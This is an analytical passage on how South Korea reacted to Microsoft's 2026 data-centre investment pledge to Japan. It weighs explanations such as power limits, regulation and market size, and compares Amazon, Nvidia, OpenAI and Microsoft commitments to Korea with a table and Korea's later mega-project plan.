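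The five partners could also publish their own numbers, which would be harder for Microsoft to inflate. If training ran at an even pace, the programme would have trained about 140,000 engineers by early December, more than enough for a first report.

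## How South Korea reacted

South Korean newspapers treated Microsoft's pledge to Japan as ordinary foreign business news. No Korean minister, politician or industry leader is known to have commented on it, and no known editorial complained that Microsoft had passed Korea over. But Korean commentators had worried for months about whether their country could attract AI investors, and the pledge is a useful test of those worries.

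### What Korean newspapers published

The Financial News, a Seoul business daily, reported the pledge on 3 April. *Microsoft to invest 15 trillion won in Japan*, by its Tokyo correspondent (Seo, 2026), listed the amount, the partners and the training target, and quoted Smith and Takaichi. Seo linked the decision to global competition in AI and to the Japanese government's support for homegrown AI, but did not mention Korea. The article named SoftBank Group as a partner, a common mistake. A photo caption also called the pledge the largest investment ever in Japan's data centre sector, although Amazon's was larger.

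Two days later the same newspaper, Financial News, published two long articles on AI infrastructure. *1,000 Trillion-Won AI Infrastructure Race Heats Up* (2026) covered Microsoft's worldwide spending and its $7 billion power project in Texas, but not its pledge to Japan. *Korea Aims for Top 3 in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described Korea's stalled data centre bill without mentioning Microsoft or Japan. Either article would have been a natural place to mention the pledge if it had alarmed the newspaper's journalists.

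A weekly newsletter for the data centre industry, *2026년 4월 첫째주 News Update* (2026), collected Korean headlines from that week. The only one about the Japanese pledge was neutral, and the next one said that Amazon was betting on Korea. The following week's issue, *2026년 4월 둘째주 News Update* (2026), had no headline about the pledge but several about Korea's power shortages and residents' objections to data centres. There is no sign of a wider controversy, but these lists are a small sample, and a columnist elsewhere may have written that Korea had lost out.

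The underlying complaint predates the pledge. In November 2025, the Financial News editorial *Japan's 40% Tax Credit for Advanced Industry Investment* (2025) urged Korea to copy a Japanese tax proposal. In December, after SoftBank Group chairman Masayoshi Son met President Lee Jae Myung, the newspaper's editorial *Advice from Masayoshi Son, Who Identified 'Energy' as Korea's Weakness* (2025) called on the country to heed Son's warning about energy. MLex's *South Korea all out to build more data centers* also blamed outdated regulations and a failure to attract global technology companies.

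### Whether Microsoft passed Korea over

The best evidence for the complaint is Microsoft's pledges to other countries. In the same week as the Japanese pledge, it promised Singapore $5.5 billion and Thailand $1 billion, according to headlines in the first newsletter. It is not known to have promised Korea a comparable sum in 2026. The usual explanations for the difference, some much more convincing than others, are market size, electricity, regulation, data rules, labour law and government incentives.

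Japan is the larger market. Its data centre industry had the third-highest revenue in the world in 2024, after the United States and China, according to Mallesons. Japan's economy and population are both a little over twice the size of Korea's, so Microsoft could spend twice as much there as in Korea without favouring Japan. But Singapore has only about six million people and is getting more than half as much as Japan, so size can't be the whole explanation.

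Microsoft's weaker position in Korea may matter more. Korea's competition regulator estimated that Amazon had 62 per cent of the country's cloud market in 2021 and Microsoft 12 per cent. The figures are old, but they may help explain why Amazon has made larger promises there than Microsoft.

Electricity is an obstacle. The Financial News described Korea's grid as close to saturation. Since August 2024, anyone planning to use 10 MW or more at a new site has had to score at least 70 out of 100 on a "power system impact assessment", in which technical criteria account for 60 points. Four months after the trial period began, the authorities had not told any applicant that it had passed, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government*. Critics called the rule "virtually a ban" in Asia Business Daily's *Evaluation from Establishment to Employment and Finance*. Kim Su-hyun, a researcher at the Korea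 Data Center Association, said some consultants were asking for more than 100 million won (about $66,000) per 10 MW to prepare the paperwork.

A refusal or a long delay matters more than that fee, which is trivial for a site costing hundreds of millions of dollars. The rule has not stopped every project, as Amazon and SK Group, one of Korea's largest conglomerates, broke ground on a large data centre in 2025. Building in Japan is hardly easier, given the long waits for a grid connection around Tokyo. Large industrial users in Korea have recently paid roughly 180 won (12 US cents) per kilowatt-hour for electricity, about the same as in Japan.

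The argument about regulation is stronger. In early April 2026, Korea's special bill on AI data centres had stalled because ministries disagreed. The Financial News reported that the trade ministry wanted to let data centres buy electricity directly from power producers, while the finance ministry feared distortions in the power market and lower tax revenue. The trade ministry also wanted looser rules on location, while the environment ministry wanted stricter checks on water and heat. An investor could accept either outcome more easily than not knowing which to expect. But Japan's own planning rules are also unclear, so they are unlikely to be what attracted Microsoft.

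Data rules give Microsoft a smaller public-sector market in Korea than in Japan. Japan has approved Azure for its Government Cloud. In Korea, Microsoft received a security certificate for public-sector cloud services in December 2024, but only at the lowest of three grades, which covers systems without personal data. But a rule that keeps data in the country can also be a reason to build data centers there.

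Labour law is the least convincing explanation. Business groups have criticised a law in force since March 2026 that lets subcontractors' workers bargain with the company that controls their working conditions. The law could complicate construction, but builders are scarce in Japan too. A data centre needs few staff once it opens. Microsoft's operations centre in Busan, South Korea, had about 50, according to a Microsoft fact sheet (2025).

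Government incentives don't clearly favour Japan. The Japanese proposal that the Financial News praised offered companies a tax credit of up to 40 per cent in fields such as AI and semiconductors, rising to 50 per cent for joint research with universities. The higher rate suggests that the credit was meant to reward research more than data centre construction. Mallesons describes Japan's data centre subsidies as generally limited, and the largest known grants for AI computing have gone to Japanese companies. In Korea, foreign investments of more than $2 million in data centres that use certain new technologies may qualify for incentives, according to Mallesons.

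Microsoft has promised Japan far more than Korea, and Korea's power and planning rules may be part of the reason. But the evidence does not establish the broader complaint that American technology companies in general have passed Korea over.

### What Korea has been promised

Amazon is the clearest counterexample. In June 2025 it promised more than $4 billion for an AI data centre with SK in the industrial city of Ulsan. In October it added $5 billion for several more data centres by 2031, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest Another $5 Billion in South Korea Data Centers* (2025). According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon to Invest $5 Billion in South Korea AI Data Centers*, these will be in Incheon and Gyeonggi, both near Seoul, and Lee's office called the pledge the largest direct foreign investment in Korea. Amazon had said in 2023 that it would invest 7.85 trillion won in Korea by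 2027.

The Ulsan site was under construction in November 2026, according to Newsway's *한국이 AI 데이터센터 명당?* (2026). Its planned capacity is about 100 MW by 2029, roughly the low end of the capacity estimated for Microsoft's entire Japanese pledge.

Nvidia's promise is different because Korean buyers will be paying an American company. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the Korean government and four companies. *The Real Bottleneck of the AI Era* (2026), a blog post, lists SK, Hyundai Motor Group (50,000 GPUs) and Naver Cloud (more than 60,000) among the buyers. At the price Sakura paid for its last batch of B200 chips, 260,000 GPUs would cost about $19.5 billion, nearly twice Microsoft's pledge.

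The blog's main question is where Korea will find the power to run the 260,000 GPUs. Based on Sakura's figures for current AI servers, they would need about 570 MW, including cooling, or three to six times what Microsoft's pledge is likely to add in Japan. There is no public count of how many Nvidia has delivered.

OpenAI's projects are the least certain. The company signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK in October 2025, covering memory chips and possible data centres. In April 2026 the Financial News reported that SK Telecom planned to build a very large AI data centre with OpenAI in the southwest. Seven months later, OpenAI was still discussing cooperation with Samsung and SK, according to Newsway. Anthropic, another American developer, had signed an agreement with SK Telecom.

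In September 2024 Microsoft and the Korean telecoms company KT announced a five-year partnership worth 2.4 trillion won, and in 2025 KT began selling a secure cloud built on Azure that keeps data in Korea. In that respect Korea is ahead of Japan, where Microsoft's service with Sakura is still under discussion. It is unclear how much of the 2.4 trillion won comes from Microsoft or how much the two companies have spent.

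The table uses exchange rates of 1,510 won to the dollar, the rate Seo used for the Japanese pledge, and 160 yen to the dollar. The yearly spending figures assume equal spending each year.

| Deal | Who pays | Amount | Period | Average per year | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in Japan | Microsoft | $10 billion | 2026–2029 | $2.5 billion | No new site named |
| Amazon in Japan | Amazon | $14.1 billion | 2023–2027 | $2.8 billion | Fourth year of five |
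| Oracle in Japan | Oracle | More than $8 billion | 2024–2034 | More than $0.8 billion | Third year of ten |
| Amazon in Korea, 2023 pledge | Amazon | $5.2 billion | 2023–2027 | $1 billion | Fourth year of five |
| Amazon and SK in Ulsan | Amazon, with SK adding its own money | More than $4 billion from Amazon | 2025–2029 | About $1.1 billion | Under construction |
| Amazon in Incheon and Gyeonggi | Amazon | $5 billion | To 2031 | About $0.8 billion | Announced |
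| Microsoft and KT in Korea | Split unclear | $1.6 billion | 2024–2029 | $0.3 billion | Secure cloud on sale, spending unpublished |
| Nvidia GPUs for Korea | Korean government and companies | More than 260,000 GPUs, no total price | No common deadline | – | Number delivered unpublished |
| OpenAI with Samsung and SK | Undecided | None | None | – | In talks |
| Korean plan for AI data centres | Mainly companies, including SK and Naver | $660 billion | To 2035 | About $70 billion | Government plan |

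Amazon is promising Korea more per person each year than it is promising Japan. Its two newest Korean pledges come to about $1.9 billion a year, or $37 per person, compared with $23 for its Japanese pledge and $20 for Microsoft's. Adding Amazon's 2023 pledge would raise the Korean figure to about $56, but some of that money may overlap with its Ulsan investment.

The total in the last row of the table is 66 times Microsoft's pledge, but it is a government target that depends mainly on companies' future decisions. Korean newspapers also reported that Samsung and SK Hynix would invest 800 trillion won ($518 billion) in chip plants, which PBS covered in *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants* (2026). That is Korean money for making chips, so it doesn't show whether foreign companies want to run data centres in Korea.

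Investment figures also leave out memory chip sales, Korea's largest source of income from AI. A headline in the April newsletter put SK Hynix's deals with Microsoft and Google at roughly 100 trillion won, or about $66 billion. Even if Microsoft's share were only a fifth of that, it would pay SK Hynix more than it has promised to invest in Japan. AI servers need large amounts of memory, so Korean chipmakers will probably profit from the Japanese data centres too.

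The Korean company SK plans to build an AI data centre in Japan, which raised questions in Korea because the government wants large companies to invest in Korea's regions, according to The Korea Times' *SK to build AI data center in Japan amid gov’t push* (2026).

### What Korea and Microsoft did next

Lee announced a much larger plan on 29 June. It consists of three industrial "mega-projects" costing 1,558 trillion won, or about $1 trillion (Theresia, 2026, *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*). About 1,000 trillion won is for AI data centres and related investment, with a target of 18.4 gigawatts by 2035, and the government named the centres a national strategic industry (Han, 2026, *Pouring 1,000 trillion into the 'heart of AI'*). The first phase would provide about 8.4 gigawatts.

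Nothing suggests that Microsoft's pledge to Japan prompted the plan. Lee had already promised AI infrastructure in his campaign, and in April his government was aiming for about 100 trillion won of private investment over five years in AI data centres, power grids and other new industries. The opposition People Power Party's objection was also unrelated to Japan. It criticised the new plan as government interference and raised the possibility of a parliamentary inquiry, according to GR Korea's *Korea's Quantum Leap* (2026).

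The budget looks tight. In August, Kim Hyun-ah (2026) reported a cost of 70 trillion won per gigawatt in *1 GW Costs 70 Trillion Won, but Not a Single Company Benefits*, which would put 18.4 gigawatts at about 1,290 trillion won. Kim also described complaints that the tax credit for AI data centres excluded leased sites and supporting facilities and gave cloud services only 1 per cent. The science ministry wanted the credit to cover rented data centres, while the finance ministry defended the restriction. Excluding leased sites matters for foreign companies because they often rent.

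Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon launched an alliance of data centre companies in Seoul on 29 July, according to *AI 데이터센터 국가전략 산업화 ‘시동’…AIDC 얼라이언스 출범* (Song, 2026). The alliance can lobby for changes to the tax credit but has no means of adding power lines.

Microsoft's reported activity in South Korea since April has been modest. That month it opened a training laboratory for data centre workers with the city of Busan, and a second class graduated in September (Park, 2026, *부산시·마이크로소프트, ‘데이터센터 아카데미’ 2기 수료생 배출*). In November, Newsway reported that Microsoft was pursuing a third data centre in Busan. Newsway asked in its headline whether Korea had become a prime location for AI data centres, nearly the opposite of the complaint that investors were passing it over. But these projects need a lot of power and many permits, and Microsoft is not known to have announced a budget or opening date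 for the third site.
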